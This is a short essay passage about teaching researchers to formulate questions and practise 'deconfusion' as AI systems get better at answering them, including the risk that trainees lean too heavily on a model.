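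For now, teaching formulation is probably more valuable than it was. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and choosing questions looks like one of them. A bad question also does more damage when a machine can answer it precisely within an hour. But if a course takes years to show benefits, its value depends on AI systems staying worse than people at choosing questions. That assumption is safer for one part of deconfusion, judging whether a definition captures what people meant, because a Lean proof can't settle that.

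AI systems could also make deconfusion easier to practise. A trainee who drafts a definition of "goal" could ask a model to derive its consequences and learn the same day that, under her definition, a rock has goals. Trainees would get more practice this way, but they would still have no answer key. If a trainee lets the model decide which counterexamples matter, she may end up like the Turkish students who did well with a chatbot but worse than their classmates when they had to work without it.
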